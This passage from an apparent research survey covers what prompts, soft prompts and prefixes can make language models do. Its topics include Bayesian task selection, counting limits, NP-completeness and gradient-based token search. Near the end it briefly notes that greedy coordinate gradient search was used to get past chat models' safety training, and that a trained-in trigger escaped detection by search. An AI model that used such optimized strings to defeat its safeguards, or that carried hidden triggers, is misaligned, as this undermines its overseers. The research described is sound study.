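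All these proofs choose the transformer's weights to suit the prompt. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, showed that random weights are enough if the input is a single token. Their transformer has one attention layer with one head, and it has had no training at all. Their soft prompt makes it imitate a statistical method called the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which predicts a function's value at x by averaging known values at other points. A known point xᵢ gets the weight

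exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)

so nearby points count most, and h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. If the function is 5 at x = 0 and 9 at x = 1, and h is 0.5, the estimate is 7 halfway between them and about 5.5 at x = 0.

Attention is also a weighted average with exponentiated scores. For each known point, Hsu and Lai solve linear equations to find a prompt vector whose score matches the exponent, up to a term that cancels, and whose value is the known function value. The input token also attends to itself, so they raise all the prompt's scores by the same amount until the token's weight on itself is negligible. With random Gaussian weights, the equations have a solution with probability one.

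Approximating a function precisely can take many prompt vectors. For a fairly smooth function on a ten-dimensional space, halving the squared error takes roughly 64 times as many vectors, and the vectors also have to get longer. This difficulty comes mostly from the problem rather than from prompting, because no method that learns a function from noisy samples can improve on this rate by much.

### How both kinds of theorem can be true

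The input in Hsu and Lai's theorem is a single token, so there is no attention among text tokens to reorder. Two different inputs also can't share a last token, which rules out the conflict in Wang, Chauhan and colleagues' example. Nearly all the information in the answer comes from the prompt, and the input only determines which part of the prompt the model reads.

For longer inputs, a universality proof can use weights chosen to tell all the relevant inputs apart, so the prompt only has to select what the model does with them. A proof of a limit instead takes the weights as given and identifies a task that no prompt can make the model perform. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues could therefore prove both kinds of result in one paper.

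Kuratov and colleagues recovered up to 1,568 tokens from a single vector, which is also consistent with this account. The frozen model had to write out one stored text, with no user text to process. The result shows that a vector can hold a lot of information, but not that it can make a model process a new input in any way we choose.

Petrov and colleagues argue that real models don't work like the lookup tables they constructed, because developers train real models on tokens, not soft vectors. What a prefix can do with a trained model therefore depends on what the model has already learned. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) use this dependence to derive limits that only changing the weights can overcome.

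### Prefixes in larger models

Prefix tuning has largely gone out of use for recent language models because it tends to do worse than LoRA. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, doubt that fixed attention patterns are the reason. They tuned prefixes for LLaMA2-7B-Chat and examined the last layer's attention among the text's own tokens, rescaled to leave out the prefix's share. It differed clearly from the original model's pattern. They show this for only one text from each of two datasets, but one would expect it, because the result of Petrov and colleagues applies to a layer that receives the same activations with and without the prefix. By the last layer of a deep model, the prefix has changed the activations many times.

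Wang, Chen and colleagues also compared the activations at layer 18 of a Qwen model before and after tuning, using a similarity scale where 1 means no difference. The similarity was 0.998 after LoRA and 0.824 after tuning a prefix of 32 vectors, and it fell further with a longer prefix. So the prefix changed these activations more than LoRA did, even though it performed worse on the tasks.

They attribute this to a trade-off in the averaging formula. If a prefix takes a large share of the attention, the output depends less on the text, and if it takes a small share, it has little effect. The prefix's share also depends on the length of the text. When all tokens get equal scores, a prefix of 32 vectors gets 24% of the attention in front of a 100-token text but only 0.3% in front of 10,000 tokens. Steering avoids this problem because it adds its vector outside the weighted average, so a longer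 text doesn't dilute it.

Their alternative does something similar. It replaces the prefix with a trained matrix M and adds its contribution to the ordinary attention output:

t′ᵢ = tᵢ + φ(qᵢ)ᵀ M

Here qᵢ is the query at position i and φ is a fixed non-linear function. In effect, the method steers the attention output with a vector that depends on the query. Wang, Chen and colleagues compared it with the other methods at classifying emotions and topics and answering questions about dates. They trained each method on one example per class, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five trials.

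| Model and task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Tuned prefix | PrefixMemory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, emotions | 32.7 | 36.2 | 5.6 | 45.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, topics | 92.6 | 90.1 | 61.3 | 92.7 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, dates | 38.8 | 67.4 | 21.3 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, emotions | 37.8 | 26.8 | 21.2 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, topics | 94.4 | 89.5 | 82.0 | 96.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, dates | 67.4 | 61.4 | 52.0 | 76.6 |

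The tuned prefix scored lowest every time. On LLaMA's date questions it scored 21%, where guessing among the six answers would give about 17%. But these scores depend more on how well each method learns from a handful of examples than on what it can express. Full fine-tuning can make every change that LoRA can, but it scored 29 points lower than LoRA on the same date questions.

Training details may also have hurt the prefixes. Wang, Chen and colleagues report a single learning rate, and Li and Liang had found that training a prefix directly is very sensitive to the learning rate. Li and Liang got better results by using a small network to generate the prefix during training, then discarding the network. In *Revisiting Prefix-tuning*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found that generating the prefix this way is a key factor in whether prefixes match full fine-tuning. They argue that it helps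 by making the prefix's keys and values share a structure, which lets the prefix learn from fewer examples.

The new design shows that a model can keep its weights frozen without falling behind LoRA. With 50,000 training examples, a Qwen model for mathematics solved 60% of a set of competition problems with the new method and 47.5% with LoRA. We can't tell from this result whether the trade-off was to blame, because the design both takes the prefix out of the weighted average and replaces the prefix vectors with a more flexible matrix.

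### Soft prompts and their nearest words

Looking up the word nearest to each of a soft prompt's vectors and reading the result as an instruction can be misleading. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi and colleagues (2022) trained soft prompts to perform one task while keeping the vectors close to the words of an unrelated text, even one describing a contradictory task. These prompts performed within about 2% of the best soft prompts of the same length.

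This is possible because a vector with hundreds or thousands of coordinates can move in many directions and still have the same nearest word. But the model computes with the exact vector, so a small offset from the word's embedding can matter more than the word itself.

Replacing the vectors with their nearest words discards these offsets, which may be why Akar's soft tokens stopped working once they were replaced. Some written prompt might still work when this kind of replacement fails, since the best one may use words far from the trained vectors.

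## Which tasks a prompt can select from what a model has learned

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain why a prompt's effect depends on what a model has already learned. In their account, a trained model behaves like a Bayesian predictor over the tasks in its training data, and a prompt is evidence about which of those tasks is at hand.

### A prompt as evidence

A task here is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, such as the flips of a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. The training program repeatedly picks a task at random, generates a sequence from it and adjusts the network to make that sequence more probable. The network never receives the name of the task, so it can only predict well by inferring the task from the tokens so far. If the network is flexible enough and training fully converges, its predictions become

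P(next token | text) = Σ P(next token | task, text) · P(task | text)

where the sum runs over all the tasks. The last factor is the posterior probability of a task. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the task's prior probability, which is how often the task came up in training, times the probability that the task would produce the text. A prompt changes the posterior, but it can't add a task to the sum.

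The prompt that best selects a task may not look like typical data from that task. Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, studied predictors for two coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 70%. They searched every possible prompt up to a maximum length for the one that best selects the 70% coin. For an ideal predictor, the best prompt is always all heads, even though the 70% coin averages only seven heads in ten flips. A head is 3.5 times as likely from the 70% coin as from the other, and a tail is 0.375 times as likely, so seven heads and three tails favor the 70% coin by 339 to 1, while ten heads favor it by about 276,000 to 1.

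### When some text prompt is optimal

Genewein and colleagues call a prompt optimal if the prompted model predicts the target about as well as the best possible predictor for it. They argue that such a prompt, made of ordinary tokens, exists for an ideal Bayesian predictor if the target is a single task with nonzero prior probability. A long enough prompt can then concentrate nearly all the posterior probability on that task.

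Their main example is a network trained on coins whose probability of heads, θ, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After a prompt of L flips with h heads, the posterior is proportional to θ^h (1 − θ)^(L−h). Averaging θ over this posterior gives the predicted probability of heads:

(h + 1) / (L + 2)

Suppose the target is a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A six-flip prompt can only produce the predictions 1/8, 2/8 and so on up to 7/8. The two closest to 0.2 are 0.25, from a prompt with one head, and 0.125, from a prompt with none.

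A prompt of three tails gives a prediction of exactly 0.2. But if the next flip is a head, the prediction jumps to about 0.33, because three flips are weak evidence. A prompt of 98 flips with 19 heads also gives 0.2, and another head raises the prediction only to 0.208. The prompt has to be long to keep the prediction near 0.2 as new flips arrive.

### Mixtures of tasks

Now suppose each sequence comes from one of two equally likely coins, with θ = 0.2 or θ = 0.8. After three heads and a tail, the odds are 16 to 1 in favor of the 0.8 coin, so the best predictor gives heads a probability of 0.76. The network trained on all coins gives 0.67 after the same flips, because it still assigns some probability to every coin in between.

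No prompt made of flips can fix this, because the posterior θ^h (1 − θ)^(L−h) has a single peak, at θ = h/L, so it can't have peaks at both 0.2 and 0.8. More flips only make the peak narrower. Genewein and colleagues extend this result to any case where the logarithms of the prior and the likelihood are both concave functions of θ, meaning they never curve upward.

The limit depends on the prior and has several exceptions. If the network trained on only two coins, with θ = 1/3 and θ = 2/3, a prompt with equally many heads and tails keeps both at their original probabilities. An unusual prompt can also turn an uneven prior into a nearly even split. If 99% of the training sequences came from a fair coin and 1% from a coin that always lands tails, a prompt of seven tails in a row leaves the fair coin at 44% and the other at 56%.

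The training data could also contain the mixture as a separate task. Genewein and colleagues construct a predictor whose prompt is a short program that can specify any mixture. They consider this construction artificial, but internet text includes statistics exercises in which someone draws one of two coins from a bag. If a language model has learned to follow such descriptions, a sentence might select a mixture that no list of coin flips could.

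The Solomonoff mixture is a theoretical predictor that combines all computable distributions. For each of these distributions, some prompt makes the mixture approximate it over a given stretch of text, but the prompt may have to be extremely long. Whether a short prompt would work is an open problem.

### Substantially new tasks

Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior, so a task with a prior of zero has a posterior of zero whatever the prompt. This limits the model only if the task needs predictions that no trained task supplies. A coin with bias θ = 0.2137 may never have appeared in training, but a network that has learned to handle coins of every bias can still predict its flips.

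The predictor for the 20% and 70% coins can't do the same for a 60% coin. A prompt that leaves the two coins at odds of 1 to 4 gives a prediction of exactly 0.6 for the next flip. But as more flips from the 60% coin arrive, they favor the 70% coin, which is closer to 60%, and the prediction drifts toward 0.7. When Wenliang and colleagues searched for the best prompt for the 60% coin, its length and share of heads varied erratically as they changed the setup, until the prompt settled on all heads, which selects the 70% coin.

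It is hard to say which tasks are substantially new to a large language model, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody has a list of the tasks in the training data. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) ran a small test, giving several open models three worked examples of a logical operation, with or without its name. The operations were XOR, which outputs 1 if two bits differ, and XNOR, which outputs 1 if they match. Adding the word "XOR" raised accuracy substantially, even compared with a full description of the rule, while adding "XNOR", which is about 15 times rarer in books, didn't help. This fits the idea that a word selects a procedure that training has tied to it, though the models may also have been worse at XNOR for other reasons.

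A model could still compute XNOR by working out XOR and flipping the result. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) analyze this workaround in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*. A task with zero prior may break into steps the model has learned, and a prompt can then select those steps one after another. Their bound on the final error adds up the errors of the steps, so one unreliable step can spoil the result. They assume someone supplies the plan and leave open how a model would find it.

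### Soft prompts on one coin and on two

Soft prompts fall outside this theory because no coin produces them, so Bayes' rule can't predict what follows them. Genewein and colleagues tested them on a small transformer with a single attention layer and a small LSTM, an older design that reads one token at a time and stores information in a fixed-size memory. They trained both networks on 100-flip sequences from coins of every bias, then tuned them for a target using 50-flip sequences.

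They compared four ways of choosing a six-position prefix. An exhaustive search tried all 64 sequences of heads and tails. The other three trained the prefix by gradient descent, with increasing freedom:

- each position is a blend of heads and tails, with shares that add up to one;
- each position is any pair of numbers, which the network then embeds as it would a token;
- each position is any vector of 128 numbers in the embedding space, as in the soft prompts of Lester and colleagues.

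They also tried five ways of tuning weights: tuning the embedding, the output layer, both of these, or all the weights, and applying LoRA to the transformer alone. They scored each method by its extra prediction error compared with a predictor that knows the coin.

When the target was the single 20% coin, soft prompts in the embedding space made both networks optimal, but the other three kinds of prefix fell short. Most of the weight-tuning methods also did very well. The soft prompts lost little accuracy on test sequences of 200 flips, four times the training length.

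No prefix reached the optimum on the two-coin mixture. Soft prompts improved on the untuned networks, but lengthening them from 6 to 25 vectors barely helped. Tuning all the weights closed the gap to the optimum, as did LoRA on the transformer and two of the embedding and output variants on the LSTM. Unless gradient descent missed a better soft prompt, soft prompts face the same limit as text, although the theory doesn't imply this.

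A soft prompt of six vectors brought an untrained transformer with random weights close to the optimum, both on the two-coin mixture and on the harder task of predicting coins of every bias. The Bayesian account can't explain this, because an untrained network has no learned tasks to select from. This result fits better with Hsu and Lai's proof that soft prompts can make random transformers compute a wide range of functions. But the predictions deteriorated quickly after 50 flips, the sequence length used to tune the prompt, and soft prompts did almost nothing for an untrained LSTM.

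### Internal states outside the usual range

To see how the prefixes worked, Genewein and colleagues plotted the networks' internal states along the two directions in which they varied most. For ordinary flips, one direction tracked the number of flips so far and the other tracked the ratio of heads to tails. Soft prefixes moved the transformer's states well outside the region that ordinary flips occupy, yet its later states stayed stable and its predictions were better than after any six real tokens. They conclude that soft prefixes manipulate activations in ways that real tokens can't.

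The plots don't fully support that conclusion, because they reduce each state to two coordinates and compare it with only a sample of flip sequences. They show that the states are off-manifold, but not that no token sequence can reach them. Being off-manifold also didn't guarantee success, since the prefixes made of arbitrary pairs of numbers produced off-manifold states in the transformer too, but missed the optimum on the single coin.

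For the single coin, the unusual states may only have allowed a shorter prompt. A token prompt of 98 flips should keep an ideal predictor's estimate close to 0.2, so a longer prompt should produce the same behavior through ordinary states. The experiment compared soft prompts only with token prompts of the same length.

The two-coin mixture is a better test of whether such states can do something that text can't. Real flips hardly help an ideal predictor there, because they narrow its posterior when it should split in two. The soft prompt therefore probably improved on the untuned network by more than any sequence of flips could, though some of the gain may come from correcting flaws in the network's training. The soft prompt still didn't reach the optimum.

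### How far this carries over to language models

All these experiments used tiny networks and sequences of two symbols, for which the exact Bayesian predictor is known, but nobody knows it for ordinary text. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the original proof that in-context learning can be Bayesian covers an ideal predictor trained on a particular family of artificial sequences, not arbitrary prompts in natural language.

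Coin flips provide a partial check, because one can describe them to a language model and compare its predictions with the formula's. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) did this with open models such as Llama-3.1-8B. Every model started out favoring heads. Models without instruction tuning kept predicting roughly 60–80% heads even when the prompt stated a different bias. Listing actual flips in the prompt worked better, and three were enough to improve the predictions noticeably.

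When the coin changed halfway through a sequence, the predictions best fitted a version of Bayesian updating in which older flips count for less. Each new flip multiplies the existing counts of heads and tails by a factor γ below 1, then adds 1 to the appropriate count, so the total count can never exceed 1/(1 − γ). If γ were 0.9, the evidence would never amount to more than ten flips, and even in a very long prompt a single head would move a prediction of 0.2 to 0.28. A model that updates like this can't concentrate its posterior as the theory's optimal prompt requires.

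Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to the models' starting bias. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found problems with the updates as well. They showed 100 flips, one per turn of a conversation, to seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, but those of the smaller models often moved too little and those of the larger ones often overshot toward 0 or 1.

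Wenliang and colleagues also tried their search on language models, using film reviews instead of coins and positive or negative sentiment as the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a large set of candidate prompts, and the researchers measured how well GPT-2 and Gemma-3 predicted real reviews after each one. As with the coins, the best prompt didn't always match the task, since its sentiment sometimes differed from that of the reviews. The search covered only Gemini's candidates, so better prompts may exist.

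Soft prompts give more control than text over a language model's next-token probabilities. Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025), in *Distribution Prompting*, trained five-position prompts to make models of up to 8 billion parameters produce chosen probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Soft prompts generally came closer to these targets than token prompts, but both did poorly when the target probabilities were moderately spread out. Untrained models showed the same pattern, so this limit can't come from the tasks a model has learned.

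The limit on mixtures looks less strict in language models. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) prompted Llama-3 70B with addition problems whose answers were written in digits, English, French or Spanish, with 20 examples of each in random order. For a new problem, the model gave the four correct answers probabilities of 52%, 22%, 13% and 11%. So a prompt can select several tasks at once. Once the model has written the first token of an answer, it tends to continue with only one task, much as the ideal predictor for two coins settles on one after a few flips.

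Xiong and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2 model to copy one character from a string of eight. Each training sequence used the same position throughout. They then gave the model prompts that mixed examples of copying the second character with examples of copying the sixth. A Bayesian predictor limited to one task per prompt should put nearly all its probability on whichever task has clearly more examples. The network's probabilities roughly followed the proportions in the prompt. It had never trained on a mixed prompt, and the theory doesn't determine what a network does with a prompt that none of its training tasks would produce.

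## Limits of text prompts of bounded length

Some limits on text prompts hold whatever a model has learned, because there are only so many prompts of a given length. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^L prompts of L tokens. Suppose a user wants one prompt that makes the model give a particular one-token answer to each of N questions. There are V^N possible combinations of answers. If the model always picks its most probable token, each prompt produces exactly one combination. So if L is less than N, there are more combinations than prompts, and there are some combinations that no prompt of L tokens produces.

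This is why one written prompt token could select at most three of the 27 tables for A, B and C described earlier. In Llama 3.2 1B, ten-token prompts can produce at most one in 128,256 of the tables for eleven questions. Training can't change this, because the argument doesn't depend on the weights. But the argument doesn't show which tables are out of reach, and nearly all of those are arbitrary lists of tokens that nobody would want. It also sets no limit on prompts with at least as many tokens as there are questions.

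The same counting argument applies to a single question whose answer has N tokens. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends it to models that sample tokens according to their probabilities. Each prompt can give at most two answers a probability of 50% or more, so there are still too few prompts shorter than N tokens to make every possible answer that likely.

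### Two questions that become indistinguishable

Yu and colleagues also prove limits that counting alone doesn't give. In their set-up, a task is a finite list of questions with one target answer each, and the same prompt has to work for all of them. They measure success by the loss,

loss = −ln(probability that the model writes exactly the target answer and stops)

averaged over the questions. A loss of 0 means certainty, and a loss of 0.69 means a probability of 50%.

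Their incompleteness theorem states that for some sets of questions, no transformer has a suitable prompt for every set of answers. The proof uses only two questions of the same length, such as "Morning" and "Evening". Both target answers begin with the same long passage, but one ends in "AM" and the other in "PM". When the model predicts the last word, its inputs for the two questions differ in a single token. If the prompt and the passage are both long, that token has almost no influence. So if the model gives "AM" a probability of 90% after "Morning", "AM" also gets nearly 90% after "Evening", which leaves only about 10% for "PM".

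A short prompt might leave the question more influence, so Yu and colleagues rule out short prompts by counting. For example, only finitely many prompts have at most 1,000 tokens, and each makes only finitely many pairs of answers likely, so some passage of at least 1,000 tokens works with none of them. The theorem of Pasten and colleagues makes this step unnecessary, because it implies that one changed token loses its influence in any long enough text. Yu and colleagues state their result for prompts whose length is at most a fixed power of the answer's length, but their proof never uses that limit, so longer prompts don't help either.

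Like the earlier limits for deep models, the theorem depends on attention spreading out as the text grows. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that this must happen if attention scores stay within fixed bounds. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) cites this spreading as the cause of failures to find information among a million tokens. The theorem does not cover models that multiply the scores by the logarithm of the text's length.

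### Short prompts and long answers

If a prompt's length grows more slowly than the answer's, its average effect per token approaches zero as the answer gets longer. For example, a prompt whose length grows with the square root of the answer's could have about 32 tokens for an answer of 1,000. Yu and colleagues prove that for any ε > 0, there is an answer length beyond which no such prompt changes the average loss per token by more than ε.

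This happens because the answer itself becomes part of the text that the model attends to. At position i of the answer, a prompt of k tokens can change the model's scores by at most

C · k / i^u

where C depends on the model and u is any chosen number below 1. The prompt may change the first words a great deal, but it has little effect on the later ones. *LaPA²* (2025) reports measurements that fit this pattern, with the attention on a prefix of fixed length falling roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the whole text.

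Yu and colleagues conclude that if a model can't solve a long task alone, then "with high probability" it also fails with a short prompt. This probability is over the model's random choice of tokens, not over tasks, prompts or models.

This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because small changes per token add up. An average change of 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over 1,000 tokens, which can multiply the probability of the whole answer by e^10, or about 22,000. The theorem therefore allows a short prompt to raise an answer's probability from 1 in 30,000 to 73%. But if the unprompted model has an average loss of 1 per token, the answer's probability starts at e^−1000, and multiplying it by 22,000 makes no practical difference.

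So the theorem rules out getting an answer with a prompt of bounded length only if the model assigns low probability to much of that answer even after reading the correct beginning. "Answer in German" can still change a very long reply because it only has to change the first few words, after which the model would probably continue in German even without the instruction.

### Long prompts and short questions

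A very long prompt causes the opposite problem, which Yu and colleagues call the "prompt dominating answer phenomenon". If the prompt is long enough compared with the answer, the model gives that answer nearly the same probability after two different questions. The proof requires the questions to have the same length and end in the same token, and the answer to be longer than either question. The abstract mentions the equal length but not the shared last token. Chat models usually meet the last-token condition because the software puts the same formatting tokens after every question.

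With a prompt of k tokens and a question of m tokens, the model's scores after t tokens of the answer differ between the two questions by at most

C · (m + t) / k

where C is again a constant that depends on the model. Adding this up over the whole answer gives a limit that grows with the square of the answer's length. An answer ten times as long may therefore need a prompt about 100 times as long before the theorem applies.

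"High probability" again refers to the model's output. If the losses for the two questions differ by at most 0.1 and the model gives an answer to one with a probability of 90%, it gives the same answer to the other with a probability of at least 81%. For ten such questions with ten different answers, the typical probability of a correct answer can't be much above 10%, which is about the same as picking an answer at random.

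Nobody has calculated how long the prompt must be for a model in use. The constant C grows exponentially with the highest possible attention score, as in the limits for deep models above, so the required length may exceed any real context window.

### Prompts that grow with the answer

A prompt half as long as the answer still makes up about a third of the text when the answer is complete, so averaging over the text doesn't remove its influence. Yu and colleagues construct a one-layer model that relies on this. To make it write B 100 times, the user types 50 A's. The model is more likely to write another B than to stop as long as the text contains more than half as many A's as B's. After about 100 B's, stopping becomes more likely. Without the A's, the model would write almost no B's.

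They also construct a model that keeps two questions apart despite a long prompt. In one case, the prompt has 300 tokens and each question has 200, so the question still makes up 40% of the combined text.

Both models were built for the purpose, and Yu and colleagues note that not every transformer escapes the limit this way. The incompleteness theorem still holds when prompts grow in proportion to the answer, because the influence of its two short questions fades as the answer grows. By the pigeonhole count, prompts half as long as the answer cannot produce most possible answers.

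In a small experiment, Yu and colleagues gave four language models 90 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The short prompt was an instruction to write a strict step-by-step proof. The proportional prompt differed for each problem and gave the core idea of the solution in about a tenth of the solution's length. The long prompt combined all 90 hints. The table shows how many problems each model solved on the first attempt.

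| Prompt | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | LLaMA-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Short | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Proportional | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| Long | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

The short prompt tended to delay the first error in the solution, as the theory would suggest, but it didn't raise any model's score, even with ten attempts per problem. The proportional prompt did best, but it also revealed the main idea of the solution. A test of length alone would need equally long prompts without hints.

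The long prompt sometimes led a model to apply a hint meant for another problem. But it didn't dominate the answers as it does in the theorem, since the same prompt helped the models solve between 30 and 77 different problems.

### Deciding whether a prompt exists

Yu and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a suitable prompt exists, given a model, a task, a maximum loss and a maximum prompt length, is an NP-complete problem. NP is the class of problems for which a proposed solution can be checked quickly, here by running the model on the prompt. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Whether such methods exist is the P versus NP question, which was still unsolved in late November 2026, according to *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 2026).

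The proof uses a well-known NP-complete problem called 3-SAT. Given a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", the problem is to decide whether each variable can be set to true or false so that every clause holds. For each list, Yu and colleagues construct a small transformer with a token for each variable and each clause. Repeating a variable's token in the prompt makes the variable true, and leaving it out makes it false. The model computes these values from each token's share of the text.

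The task has a single question, the token for the first clause, and the target answer lists the remaining clause tokens in order. After each clause token, the model makes the next one probable only if the clause holds, so it completes the answer with a probability of at least one half only if the prompt encodes a solution. (The proof includes a separate check of whether making all the variables true, or all false, is a solution.) The problem is therefore NP-complete even for one question and one answer.

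However, the model is part of the problem's input, and the hard cases use models built for the proof, so the theorem doesn't show that finding prompts is hard for Llama 3.2 1B or for the targets people usually care about. Yu and colleagues also point out that the theorem concerns finding the best prompt, whereas in practice people usually settle for a good one.

Without a limit on text length, the question can be harder still. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied transformers that either accept or reject a text. They proved that no program can correctly determine, for every transformer in an idealized class, whether it accepts any text at all. If the arithmetic uses a fixed number of bits, as on real computers, a program can always find the answer, but it may take impractically long.

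These results matter to anyone who takes a failed search as evidence that no prompt exists. Running the model is a quick way to confirm that a prompt works, but nobody knows an equally quick way to confirm, in every case, that no prompt works. For particular models and texts, one can sometimes prove that no prompt works by bounding the computation, as Stambler and colleagues did for the texts that overwhelm their small model.

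A failed search is therefore stronger evidence that no suitable prompt exists if the same search usually finds one when it does exist. Graham and colleagues trained a trigger into a model and then searched for text that made wrong answers more likely. The search never found the trigger. If they hadn't known about it, they might have concluded that it didn't exist.

### A transformer that runs any program

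Text prompts can specify any computation if we can choose the transformer. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) constructed a single transformer, with a vocabulary of 23 tokens, that is Turing complete, meaning it can compute any function a computer program can compute.

The prompt is a program for a simple machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. Its instructions move along a tape, write a digit, jump to another instruction depending on the current digit, or halt. For example, a program that flips a digit needs five instructions:

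1. If the digit is 1, jump to instruction 4.
2. Write 1.
3. Halt.
4. Write 0.
5. Halt.

The transformer runs the program one step at a time and writes down each step. It determines the tapes' contents from the steps it has already written. When the program halts, the transformer writes the result.

This doesn't contradict the pigeonhole count, because no single prompt length is enough for all functions. A short program can compute infinitely many products because they all follow one rule. A table of N arbitrary answers usually has no description much shorter than the table itself, so the prompt has to grow with N.

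The incompleteness theorem is harder to reconcile with Turing completeness. Yu and colleagues explain the difference by saying that Qiu and colleagues constructed their transformer specially. But the theorem covers every transformer of the kind Yu and colleagues define, including specially constructed ones, and its proof allows prompts of any length.

The kind of attention matters more. Qiu and colleagues use idealized attention that gives all its weight to the highest-scoring token, so one token can decide the output however long the text gets. They also assume exact arithmetic, although they show that the required number of bits grows only slowly with the length of the computation. Their transformer writes intermediate steps before its answer, while Yu and colleagues require the answer to follow the question immediately. Intermediate text could repeat the question often enough to keep its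 influence from fading.

Qiu and colleagues' theorem depends on the constructed weights, so it doesn't apply to models that companies have already trained. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) obtained a similar result for a version of Llama 4 as Meta released it. The result uses a Lag system, a method of computing that repeatedly reads the first two symbols of a string, adds one or two symbols to the end according to a rule, and deletes the first symbol. One Lag system with 1,857 rules can carry out any computation, and an automated search found a single prompt that makes the model apply every rule correctly. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) had done the same for Gemini 1.5 Pro with 2,027 rules.

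In these experiments the prompt stays the same for every computation, and the string contains the program and its data. Other software stores the string, which can grow without limit, and shows the model only two symbols at a time, so the model never has to find a short question in a long, growing text. The pigeonhole count is no obstacle either, because the prompt has to produce only this one table of 1,857 rules, not every possible table.

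## Which outputs optimized token strings can produce

Researchers can also test a trained model directly, by having a program search for a string that produces a chosen output. Finding one proves that the output is reachable, even if the string looks senseless, but a failed search doesn't prove the output unreachable, because the program may have missed a string that works. Bhargava and colleagues ran such a search on Falcon-7b, an open model from 2023. Its vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁸ ten-token prompts, and their program tried about 26,000 of them for each target output.

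Measured success rates are therefore lower limits, and they also depend on chance. Akar searched for suffixes that would make Gemma-2-2B answer in German, using five random seeds, and the success rate varied by seed.

### Searching with gradients

Most of these programs work like Akar's, replacing one token at a time and using the gradient to choose which replacements to try. The gradient measures how the loss, here −ln of the target's probability, would change if an input vector moved slightly. Suppose embeddings had two coordinates, the current token lay at (0, 0), and the gradient there was (1, −2). Swapping in a token at (1, 1) should lower the loss by about 1, since 1 − 2 = −1, while a token at (−1, −1) should raise it by about 1. The program would therefore shortlist the token at (1, 1).

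This estimate is reliable only for small moves, and tokens can lie far apart in the embedding space, so the program runs the model on a sample of the shortlisted replacements before it picks one.

*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) traces the idea back to HotFlip, a 2018 program that changed characters to fool text classifiers. In 2020, AutoPrompt applied it to whole tokens to make language models better at tasks such as judging sentiment. AutoPrompt works on one position of the string per round, while greedy coordinate gradient, from 2023, compares replacements at every position. Its developers used it to get past the safety training of chat models.

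For prompts of up to three tokens, Bhargava and colleagues got better results with a simpler method. Their program tries every token in the vocabulary as a one-token prompt, keeps the best, and then looks for the best token to put in front of it. This search is exhaustive for one-token prompts, so a failure proves that no one-token prompt works.

### Reaching a single token

Bhargava and colleagues took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each passage, they chose a target token and searched for a prompt that, when placed before the passage, would make the target the model's most likely next token. They started with one-token prompts and went up to ten tokens. The table shows how often they succeeded.

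| Target | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| the token that really comes next | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| one of the model's 75 likeliest tokens | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| a token drawn at random from the vocabulary | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

The top row covers 5,000 passages for each of the smaller models and 500 for Falcon-40b. The middle row covers 25 passages with 75 targets each, or 10 passages for Falcon-40b, and the bottom row covers 616 passage-target pairs. At k = 10, Falcon-7b was k-ε controllable with ε = 0.03 for true next tokens and ε = 0.54 for random ones.

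The true next token is an easy target because a model often gives it a high probability even without an optimized prompt. The passages were also short, so the prompt had far more influence than it would have in front of a long document. A ten-token prompt makes up 56% of the combined text when the passage is 8 tokens long and 24% when it is 32.

But the failures probably include many reachable tokens. Each extra prompt token cut the failure rate by roughly the same factor, and nothing indicates that this stops at ten tokens. The gradient search also ran for only 34 rounds, while Akar's ran for 250.

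Among the random target tokens that the search reached, prompt length was almost unrelated to how likely the token had been beforehand. Some of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary became the top choice with four prompt tokens or fewer. Bhargava and colleagues conclude that a low prior probability doesn't mean a token is unreachable, but they don't explain why prior probability matters so little.

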